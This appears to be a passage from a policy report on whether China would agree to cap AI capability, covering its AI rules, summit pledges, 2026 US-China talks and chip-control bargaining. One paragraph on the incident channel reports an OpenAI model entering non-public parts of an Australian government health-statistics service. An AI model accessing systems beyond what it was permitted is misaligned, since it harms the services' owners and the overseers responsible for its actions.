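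Guo sounded more concerned the next day. In Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he called on countries to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He also said that no single country or company could solve the problem, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Neither answer addressed whether China would slow down if American companies did. His first remark is a poor sign for hopes that Beijing will endorse a pause, but he may have been objecting to American rivalry as much as to slowing down.

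Beijing does not appear to have taken an official position on whether anyone should build superintelligence. When the two governments described the results of Xi's visit, the White House used "super intelligence" where China used "artificial intelligence". According to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), a Chinese spokesperson said that China respected the American choice of term. The remark was about vocabulary and did not imply support for or opposition to a prohibition.

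### Rules that Chinese AI companies already face

China already regulates its AI companies more closely than the United States does, mainly to control what they show the public. Interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, forbid content that incites people to subvert the state. They require companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. TC260's 2024 technical guidance directed companies to test their models on a bank of at least 500 questions that the models should refuse, and to ensure a refusal rate of at least 95%. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

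These rules could delay or block a product, but they differ from an AI limit in what triggers them. The 2023 measures exempt AI that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public. A company could train a model with 10^27 FLOP and use it only to speed up its own research without breaking any of the content rules described above, while a start-up would need an assessment to offer the public a chatbot thousands of times smaller. Supporters of a capability ceiling worry about the large private model because an uncontrollable system could do harm before anyone released it.

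A more capable model may even be easier to censor, because it can follow complicated instructions about what to refuse. In its introduction to *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), CSET concluded from Xi's November 2025 remarks on internet governance that he sees AI as helping the Party control the internet more than threatening that control. If so, the concern behind most of China's binding AI rules gives Beijing little reason to cap capability.

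TC260 has taken a step toward rules based on capability. Its 2025 framework grades a system's risk by how intelligent it is, what it does and how widely people use it, and ten days later the committee invited organisations to help write a formal standard for such grading. The 2026 framework keeps this approach. But the frameworks call for stronger safeguards on systems with high grades, rather than banning them as a capability ceiling would. The commerce ministry's draft ban on exporting malicious-code technology also targets a dangerous capability, but it would not restrict training within China.

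The existing rules show that Beijing has much of what it would need to enforce a ceiling on AI. It knows who the main developers are, requires them to register, and can hold back their products. It would still need a way to measure the computation they use and to inspect models they do not release. Local officials might resist, because they value AI companies as sources of growth and prestige. During a campaign against smog from 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled air monitors until Beijing sent its own inspectors.

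### Targets for growth

The government has set numerical targets for spreading AI but no comparable target for restraining it. In its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets of more than 70% adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Xi told the Shanghai conference that the core industries of the "smart economy" were already worth at least 1 trillion yuan. On the same day, the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, and other departments issued a plan to supply more data, improve access to computing power and promote open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

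China's targets for AI adoption conflict less with a limit on AI than they might seem to. Factories can use more AI without anyone training a superintelligence, and a training ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would allow models much larger than China's current ones. A contributor to *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, a forum published by Stanford University's DigiChina, observed that after ChatGPT appeared, the government chose to widen access to data and computing power instead of backing handpicked companies to build AGI. If so, a high ceiling would interfere little with Beijing's economic plans, but the treaty draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would interfere a great deal, because Chinese companies already train above it and need new models to stay competitive.

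Any ceiling on AI would make it harder for Xi to win the superiority he wants. But Chinese models are behind American ones, and a ceiling that also stopped the United States would keep the gap from growing. Whether this appeals to Beijing depends on whether it expects to catch up.

### Readings of Beijing's motives

Sheehan and Singer think Beijing may be starting to take the danger seriously. Their best evidence is that the 2025 framework was meant for a domestic audience. TC260 released it at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before a United Nations meeting where China promoted a different initiative. Within four months, the first version, from 2024, had led to a draft list of technical standards, some of which are now in effect. Chinese agencies would not need to act on a document written only to impress foreigners. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology,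 considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important changes in the 2025 version because it brought existential danger into policy.

The evidence is weaker for loss of control than for AI safety in general. The finished standards that Sheehan and Singer mention are about labeling AI-generated content. Sheehan and Singer also judge that China gives more weight to development than to risk, in both rhetoric and practice.

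Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, is much more sceptical. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that Beijing wants safety talks mainly to obtain American technology, because it fears falling further behind more than it fears criminals getting dangerous models. He writes that when the two governments met to discuss AI in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He adds that Chinese military strategists see arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions to the United States hastened the Soviet decline.

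Some Chinese scholars also connect safety talks with chips. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) calls the chip issue the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity in their AI dialogue. According to the paper, China is willing to discuss AI safety and stable supply chains, but is unlikely to accept chip sales that depend on American testing and a share of the revenue. The paper says Beijing could see accepting those terms as recognising Washington's authority over the supply chain.

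That position fits McGuire's claim that Beijing wants the controls gone. But Beijing also limits purchases of American chips, which is evidence against the simpler idea that China will say whatever gets it more of those chips. McGuire's reading also does not explain why TC260 keeps writing detailed guidance for Chinese companies. A government that sincerely feared losing control of AI would still object to controls that hurt its economy, so China's objections are little evidence of whether its warnings are sincere.

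Alternatively, Beijing may have no single motive because its agencies want different things. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports in *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* that the Foreign Ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side at the 2024 meeting. The internet regulator and the ministries for science, industry and economic planning had supporting roles. Geopolitechs infers that China treated the meeting partly as a way to stabilise relations with Washington. This could explain the diplomats in McGuire's account without assuming bad faith.

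Public texts show a difference of emphasis within the Chinese government, but no evidence of a real dispute, such as one ministry blocking another's proposal for a ceiling. On 14 September 2026, a diplomat deplored fear-mongering hours before a warning about runaway AI from TC260, a standards committee, became public. The two statements are also consistent with a divided government, but agencies with different jobs can produce different statements without disagreeing. TC260 itself puts innovation first and objects to export controls, and Xi combines the same themes in his speeches.

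If agencies do disagree, Xi's view matters most. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in October that official talks are valuable because they show Chinese participants that they have a "green light from the top", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Xi has approved discussion of AI risk but has not publicly approved a ceiling on AI.

### The level of consent on offer

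In its statements, the Chinese government supports talks about risk, shared standards and some exchange of information. This doesn't amount to even acquiescence to limits, since Chinese companies already exceed the treaty draft's ceiling and official plans call for more computing power. Chinese models are probably still below 10^27 FLOP, but so far that reflects developers' limited resources rather than a decision to stop there.

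China's signature seems more plausible than the stronger forms of consent. The Chinese government supports a global framework based on consensus and has been open since 2023 to discussing a United Nations institution for AI. It could probably sign a general declaration about human control without changing its policies, but signing an agreement that sets a numerical ceiling would be a new position.

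On verification, China's texts describe Chinese authorities monitoring Chinese companies. China admits international inspectors to some civilian nuclear facilities, so it does not reject foreign inspection in every field. But it chose which facilities to offer, whereas the treaty draft would open every large computing cluster to inspection. On present evidence, China is least likely to agree to help enforce a limit on others, because it would have to join in withholding chips from third countries, a practice it has condemned since 2023.

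None of this amounts to a refusal to cap AI capabilities. Washington has not publicly offered to accept a cap if China does the same, so Beijing has not had to answer such an offer. TC260's call for research on common norms for catastrophic risks leaves open the possibility of an agreement. China would show willingness more clearly by requiring developers to stop training at a stated level of capability, even when the model is for their own use.

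## What China has agreed to at summits and in talks with the United States

Since 2023, China has made several promises about AI to other governments, which are better evidence of consent than policy papers. None limits how capable a model may become, how much computation may be used to train it, or whether its developer may publish it. The United States has not accepted such limits either, and under President Trump it has opposed global rules more openly than China has.

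### The four AI summits

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and invited China, although some British politicians objected. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, represented China. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or unintended problems in controlling AI systems. By signing, China endorsed a more specific warning about control than it had given in its own Global AI Governance Initiative a few weeks earlier. The signatories also said that frontier developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing.

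The governments agreed to identify shared risks, support research and develop policies at home, while accepting that "our approaches may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They could do all this without stopping or inspecting any training runs. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies that did not include China discussed testing models before release.

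The Seoul summit of May 2024 came closer to proposing a limit on AI. Ten countries and the EU issued a leaders' declaration without China. Chinese officials joined the ministers' session the next day but did not sign its statement, which 27 countries and the EU endorsed. The signatories planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless mitigated. Their examples of severe risks included helping non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight.

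China's absence from that statement is a bad sign, but a minor one, because the ministers set no thresholds. They promised only to work on proposals before the next summit, in Paris, and the Paris statement contained none.

In February 2025 Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing attended the Paris summit, and China joined about 60 signatories of a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain declined to sign. Vice-President JD Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while the British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The signatories' priorities included "ensuring AI is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". This wording gives little guidance on how to handle a dangerous model, and the word "open" could be used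 to argue against a ban on publishing one.

China and the United States were among the 86 countries that, along with two international organisations, endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The declaration calls for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, but its specific initiatives, on matters such as wider access to AI and shared tools, are voluntary. Two of the four main summit texts now have both countries' signatures. Both could sign because neither text required them to change anything.

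Taiwan signed none of the four, although TSMC makes most of the world's advanced processors there. Beijing opposes Taiwan's participation in international bodies as a state, so an agreement that includes China would probably need an indirect way to bind Taiwan, the most important chokepoint.

### What Chinese companies signed

The strongest promise at Seoul came from the sixteen AI companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Zhipu AI, a Beijing company now called Z.ai, and two other Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. Each company promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them.

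Of the texts described here that have Chinese signatories, this is the only one that allows for stopping development. But each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether it has reached them, and no outside body can enforce the promise. The signatories were supposed to publish their safety policies by the Paris summit. In March 2025, METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies, none of which was Chinese.

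In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, made separate pledges through a domestic industry alliance. They promised safety teams, testing and more transparency, but did not promise to stop at a stated level of risk. Companies' promises are not the state's consent, but Beijing could build on them. A regulator could require developers to publish their risk thresholds and then hold them to those thresholds.

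### Outside the network of safety institutes

After the Bletchley summit, several governments created institutes to test advanced models. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

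China has a partial counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which several universities, laboratories and state-linked research institutes presented at the Paris summit. The association is a coalition of existing organisations. It can represent Chinese experts abroad but has no clear authority to demand access to a company's unreleased model.

Joining the network would not verify China's compliance with limits on AI, because members compare testing methods and run joint exercises but do not inspect each other's data centres. China's absence still matters, because two governments enforcing a capability ceiling would have to agree on how to measure capability, and Chinese and American evaluators have had little official practice at doing that together. Scientific contact is easier. For example, China nominated an expert to the panel that advised on the first International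 AI Safety Report, which the Bletchley summit commissioned and which was published in January 2025.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI. Their officials met once while Biden was in office, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and issued no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions.

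The American and Chinese presidents reached one clear understanding when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published this, which makes it firmer than a claim by only one of them. But the understanding is narrow. It leaves each side free to use AI in early warning, targeting or advice to commanders, and provides no way to check what either has built.

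The Lima promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches required little of either president, since neither had shown any wish to let a computer make that decision. It shows that Beijing will make a specific commitment about AI to Washington. But a training limit would require China to give up something it is now doing, and the Lima promise is weak evidence that Beijing would agree to that.

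China has been less willing to make commitments in larger meetings on military AI. It endorsed a general call for responsible use at The Hague in February 2023, then declined to support a more detailed "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul the following year. At a third meeting, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of 85 countries agreed to a declaration, but China and the United States did not.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

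Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. After the first meeting, in Beijing, the Chinese foreign ministry said the leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists aircraft, beef, rare earths and Iran, but does not mention AI. Specialists consulted for DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure whether the summit's new channels would prove useful.

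Despite the omission, officials discussed AI in September during a round of trade negotiations in the United States. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed for a channel to report incidents at the same pre-summit meetings.

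Including AI in trade negotiations has given it regular meetings and the attention of senior officials, which the Geneva talks lacked. It also means that disputes over tariffs and chips can disrupt the talks on AI. China has broken off security talks over unrelated disputes before, as in July 2024, when it suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

Trump and Xi announced the results of their second summit at the end of September. The American and Chinese texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical. The two governments would hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House said the next exchange would occur "by" November, while the State Council said "in" November.

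The American vocabulary is more likely to mislead, because "super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore not a negotiation about whether to build superintelligence in the treaty draft's sense. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, although China's own text did not. This discrepancy is a reason for caution about later agreements that only American officials have described.

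### The incident channel

Under the September agreement, either government should be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving one of its models. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the purpose was to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding between the two systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

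If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company without instructions, Beijing could easily mistake the intrusion for an attack by the American government. A prompt warning through an alert channel between the two governments might prevent retaliation. But they have not said publicly what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel, or what either should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The same article describes a June incident in which an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records. It isn't clear whether Washington would have to report such a case, where the victim was a third country and the known damage was small.

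In an argument summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche cites Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example and warns that China and the United States still lack shared criteria. The Cold War record is encouraging only over a long period, since Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 but did not sign their first agreement limiting strategic weapons until 1972. A channel also works only if both sides answer it. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

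The channel's main weakness for a limit on AI is that it depends on each government reporting its own failures. A government could use it to disclose an accident, but would have no reason to report a training run it was keeping secret.

### Shenzhen

The third summit took place on 19 November 2026, three days after Washington tightened its rules on rented chips. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had discussed SI and thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails, but had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) also reports Trump's remark that both men considered guardrails good. By Trump's account, the two leaders agreed that guardrails were desirable but had not yet agreed to adopt any.

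The next day Bessent announced a more definite understanding. In remarks reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described it in three ways:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

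These three rules differ. A drone that chose its own target during a battle would break the first. It might not break the second, depending on what counts as "major", and would comply with the third if a general had ordered the battle. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", since an officer who approves hundreds of machine-generated targets an hour is involved in each decision but may not be in control of it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a week later neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

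The Chinese account is more general. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control, and Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry described no specific safety mechanism that the leaders had agreed on. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the leaders also decided to draw up an action plan for relations between the two countries. The plan could later include AI.

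| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | No mention of AI in the fact sheet | Agreement to hold a government dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September | An "SI" dialogue, with another exchange by November, and an incident channel | An AI dialogue, with another exchange in November, and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November | Trump reports agreement that minimum guardrails are good. Bessent reports agreement on human involvement in military decisions. | Xi calls for coordination and human control. The ministry describes no agreed mechanism. |

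Only the September undertakings appear in matching terms in both countries' accounts. The military understanding may well be real, because it extends what the two countries had already said about nuclear weapons, but outsiders must rely mainly on Bessent's description of it.

Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, and the three issued a short declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). It covers nuclear risk, fuel supplies and the United Nations, but not AI. In a passage objecting to the International Criminal Court, the leaders called the principle of state consent "of paramount importance". Governments that take this view of courts are unlikely to accept AI inspectors they have not invited.

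### Whether the November dialogue took place

Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that it would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. China's public summary did not list those topics. By 17 November the governments had not announced a date for a separate session.

As of early December, there appears to be no public record of such a session. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. Either way, the governments have not published a shared testing method, a definition of an incident or a schedule of further meetings.

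Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Their agenda so far is mostly trade, including tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country and the future of the trade truce. Neither government has announced an AI agreement for Miami. The leaders could make progress on AI there without settling anything about limits, for example by naming the officials who will answer the incident channel. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information.

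### The American refusal of global rules

On the day Xi urged coordination in Shenzhen, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting there that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but he said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) includes both leaders' positions. Each leader had taken much the same position at the White House in September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

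The Trump administration has consistently rejected centralised international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, stated this position to the UN Security Council in September 2025. At the New Delhi summit he repeated that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, though his government endorsed the summit's non-binding declaration. That same month the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed, to appoint a scientific panel on AI that can assess evidence but has no power to regulate.

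Washington mainly argues that it needs to stay ahead. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent argues that the lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he says cyberattackers are using. Trump has also called fears of human extinction from AI a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China, while Chinese state-backed media described the same warnings as an attempt to help the United States.

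The argument about leadership is a reasonable objection to a limit that China could secretly ignore, but in Shenzhen Trump objected to global regulation in general. The administration also has not offered to accept a limit if China admits inspectors, which would be the natural way to find out whether Beijing is serious.

In the earlier game of restraint and building, China restrains itself only if it thinks there is at least an even chance that the United States will too. Trump's statements give Beijing little reason to think so. A Chinese government that sincerely preferred a joint halt could therefore reasonably keep building, and it would act the same way as one that wanted superintelligence for itself.

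While Washington refuses, Xi can call for coordination without saying what China would give up. His government's willingness to talk is evidence that an agreement on incidents or military use is possible, but it is only weak evidence of how China would respond to a proposal to stop training at 10^27 FLOP.

American policy could change before a decades-long limit ended. The Biden administration signed the Seoul statement, and nine months later the Trump administration refused to sign the one in Paris. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have called for stricter regulation of frontier AI. But a treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and Beijing would have to consider whether the next president would keep it.

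### The undertakings compared

| Undertaking | Level of Chinese consent | American position | Limit on capability, computing power or release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signature | Signed | None |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | None, though China attended | Signed | None, only a plan to identify risk thresholds |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, from 2024 | Three Chinese companies signed, but not the state | Most leading American developers signed | Conditional, since each company sets its own thresholds |
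| Lima statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Public commitment, equivalent to signature | Same commitment | None. It restricts one military use. |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Signature | Declined | None |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Signature | Signed | None |
| Beijing summit, May 2026 | Agreement to talk | Not mentioned in its fact sheet | None |
| Washington summit, September 2026 | Public commitment to a dialogue and an incident channel | Same commitment | None |
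| "Minimum guardrails", November 2026 | Reported by Trump, with no agreed definition | Supports the idea, but opposes global rules | None stated |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | Reported by Bessent, with no published text | Says that it agreed | None. It would restrict military use. |

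## Whether chokepoints can be used to obtain consent

China has not agreed to cap its AI capabilities, and control of the chip supply chain cannot by itself hold China to a low cap. The United States could still use that control in negotiations, either to penalize China for refusing a limit or by offering to give it up in exchange for one.

### The bargaining argument

Supporters of export controls often argue that China will accept a mutual limit only if it expects to lose the race that would follow a refusal. They reason that a country with far fewer chips than its rival should prefer a deal that stops both. If Washington first gave China equal access to chips, China would be well placed to race and would have less reason to agree. They compare this to arms control, where a country should give up weapons as part of a treaty, not before signing one. Supporters add that the controls have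 already done their diplomatic damage, so easing them now would give up the advantage without winning back much goodwill.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that Beijing will reject any slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress and trade that threat for a deal that binds both countries.

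Critics reply that Washington already has plenty of leverage over China, but that the two governments lack trust and chip controls reduce it further. Lifting some of the controls would restore some trust, but there would still be less than if the United States had never imposed them. Neither Biden nor Trump imposed them to obtain a pause, so Beijing has little reason to see them as a first step toward negotiating one.

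The controls could also reduce support for a deal in Washington. The further ahead the United States is, the more it gives up by accepting an equal ceiling. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit strategic weapons in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers of long-range missiles. One case proves little, but it suggests that the stronger side may also need a reason to negotiate.

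The bargaining argument shows that giving chips away unconditionally would weaken Washington's position, but not that tighter controls would bring an agreement closer. If China were losing the race, it would value a limit on American AI, but this could lead to an agreement only if the United States offered such a limit.

### Three policies on trading chips

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, wants to increase the pressure and keep chips out of the talks. He estimates that much stricter controls could extend the American lead from eight months to between eighteen and twenty-four months. He argues that Beijing might then fear American AI enough to want even modest limits on it, and would be more likely to keep an agreement because superior American models could help detect cheating. He rejects both loosening the controls and waiting for an AI equivalent of the Cuban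 Missile Crisis as gambles, the first on China's goodwill and the second on a disaster.

McGuire thinks rivals can cooperate on safety while they compete. In his Council on Foreign Relations debate with the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, he said the United States had quietly worked with the Russians on locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, also opposes trading "chips for safety", which means easing controls in return for Chinese promises about safety. Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, is more hopeful about China's motives. The Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said its results resembled his company's. Singer would start with an exchange of testing methods, such as how to organise teams that try to make a model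 misbehave, while keeping the most sensitive techniques secret.

Others want to separate safety from trade for different reasons. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, prefer a modest technical exchange to an arms-control negotiation. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, argues that existential risks must not be used as bargaining chips. She notes that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could be another attempt at containment. Separation would be hard to maintain. According to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, the same summit produced the incident channel, a Chinese promise to buy American coal and a two-month extension of the trade truce.

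Mallaby supported the controls in 2023 but changed his mind after a book tour in China in 2026, where people raised AI safety unprompted. He told The Wire China that he would not give up the controls unilaterally, but that removing or loosening them to get a non-proliferation deal would be "a trade worth considering". Under the deal he has in mind, both governments would review models before release and stop companies from publishing the weights of dangerous ones. He expects other countries to follow because none has its own supply of the technology.

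| | McGuire | Singer | Mallaby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Tighten them and keep them out of the talks | Do not trade them for safety promises | Loosen or remove them in return for a deal |
| Subject of the talks | AI safety | Testing for extreme risks | Joint control over the release of dangerous models |
| Reason for China to agree | Fear of a growing American lead | Shared fear of misuse | Shared fear of misuse, and access to chips |

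Mallaby admits his evidence is limited. He had about 30 conversations over eight days, and his Chinese translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in doing anything but accelerating. The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith objected to the nuclear comparison because it is much harder to define a forbidden use of AI than to recognise a weapon.

Mallaby may also be offering chips for something Beijing would do anyway, since it has its own reasons to keep dangerous models from criminals. He replies that China might restrict such a model at home but still let foreigners download it. That risk is a good reason to seek an agreement on release, but a weaker reason to offer chips in exchange, because China could also use them to train more powerful models in secret.

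### Whether the United States would offer a trade

Pressure gives China a reason to sign only if signing would bring relief. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that strong chip controls "should not be up for negotiation", according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). If the controls will stay whatever China does, Washington has to offer something else, most obviously a limit on its own AI.

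McGuire allows for modest limits of this kind. But he also said in his debate with Mallaby that America's enduring policy should be to keep as large a lead as possible. That policy would be hard to combine with an equal ceiling, under which China could eventually catch up. As long as Trump opposes global rules on AI, the United States is not offering even modest limits.

The Trump administration has been willing to loosen chip controls in exchange for rare-earth magnets and a share of sales, rather than for limits on AI. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* describes the result as a two-way contest for leverage, because Beijing can restrict minerals in return. Each concession Washington makes to keep minerals flowing leaves it with less to offer in exchange for limits on AI.

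Congress could make the controls harder to trade for Chinese consent. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that one Senate proposal would let lawmakers review licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. Such a law would make China more likely to believe a threat to keep the controls but less likely to believe a promise to lift them.

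Controls could also help by giving the United States enough of a lead to stop first. *Recursive Self-Denial*, by the China research firm Rhodium Group, summarises the view of Anthropic and others that America can safely slow down only if China does too. If Chinese developers kept advancing at their present pace, a six-month halt by American companies would cut an eight-month lead to two months and an eighteen-month lead to a year. With the longer lead, Washington could use the halt to invite China to join. The halt would give Beijing better evidence of American intentions than any statement, but the US government would have to be willing to give up part of its lead.

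### How long the leverage would last

Rhodium Group compared a transactional policy, under which Chinese firms could rent American computing power through large American cloud companies, with strict enforcement and no H200 sales. It estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms in 2030:

| American policy | Weak growth in Chinese chip production | Strong growth |
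|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 17 times | 5 times |

If Chinese production grows weakly, moving from strict controls to the transactional policy would multiply China's computing power relative to America's by 3.4, compared with only 1.7 if production grows strongly. Washington would therefore get more in return for easing the controls now than after Chinese factories have expanded. Smuggling also reduces what Washington would get, and Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint is outdated, partly because of smuggling.

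Beijing may not want American chips in exchange for its consent. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that the chips Washington had licensed were still not being shipped in September 2026. Two months later, AsiaOne quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on the "paucity of orders" from China for the H200. *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (MacCarthy, 2026) explains that Chinese officials prefer a temporary gap in capability to permanent dependence on a supplier that could cut them off. Chinese companies evidently still want American computing power, since they smuggle and rent it, but the government would do the negotiating.

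Offering chips as an inducement would help Washington enforce a deal because it could stop supplying them, but Beijing is reluctant to rely on them for the same reason. This problem is most acute with rented computing power. As McGuire points out, an American cloud company could switch it off at once, whereas a ban on selling chips takes years to have its full effect. Chipmaking machines would presumably appeal more to Beijing because they would make China more independent, but for that reason Washington could use them as leverage only once.

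Giving China chips in exchange for its consent would also increase its ability to break the agreement. The nearly 900,000 H200s that China could have bought under the January 2026 rules would be enough for three simultaneous 100-day runs at Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 FLOP. A deal that supplied them would need a way to check how China used them.

### From signature to compliance

A government can sign a limit to get chips and then break it. McGuire expects China to do this and considers its record on arms control poor. In the best-known precedent, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built an enormous germ-weapons programme. The treaty gave nobody the power to inspect the programme. The understanding between the United States and China on military AI also has no announced means of inspection.

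Whether a signatory complies depends on its chance of being caught and on what happens if it is. Let *G* be what a government would gain from an undetected violation, *P* what it would lose if others caught it in time, and *q* the probability that they would. Cheating is worth (1 − *q*)*G* − *qP* on average, so a government that cares only about these gains and losses will comply if

*q* ≥ *G*/(*G* + *P*).

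If the gain from a violation equals the penalty, inspectors need at least an even chance of catching it to deter it. If the penalty is three times the gain, a one-in-four chance is enough. Chokepoints can increase the penalty, since a violator would lose its foreign chips, and verification increases the chance of detection. But the penalty will shrink as China makes more of its own chips. If a government believed that superintelligence would bring it world dominance, the gain could be so large that only near-certain detection would deter it. For example, if the gain were nine times the penalty, inspectors would need a 90% chance of catching a violation.

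### How to verify a limit

McGuire writes that any AI safety agreement with China would be "impossible to verify". Scher and Thiergart think countries could probably verify many kinds of agreement, even in the near future. Much of this disagreement is about whether governments would admit inspectors. Scher and Thiergart assume governments strongly want an agreement and will admit inspectors, who can make up for technology that does not yet exist. McGuire describes a China that wants to catch up and would have little reason to admit them.

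| Method | Readiness | What inspectors would need from China | What outsiders could do alone |
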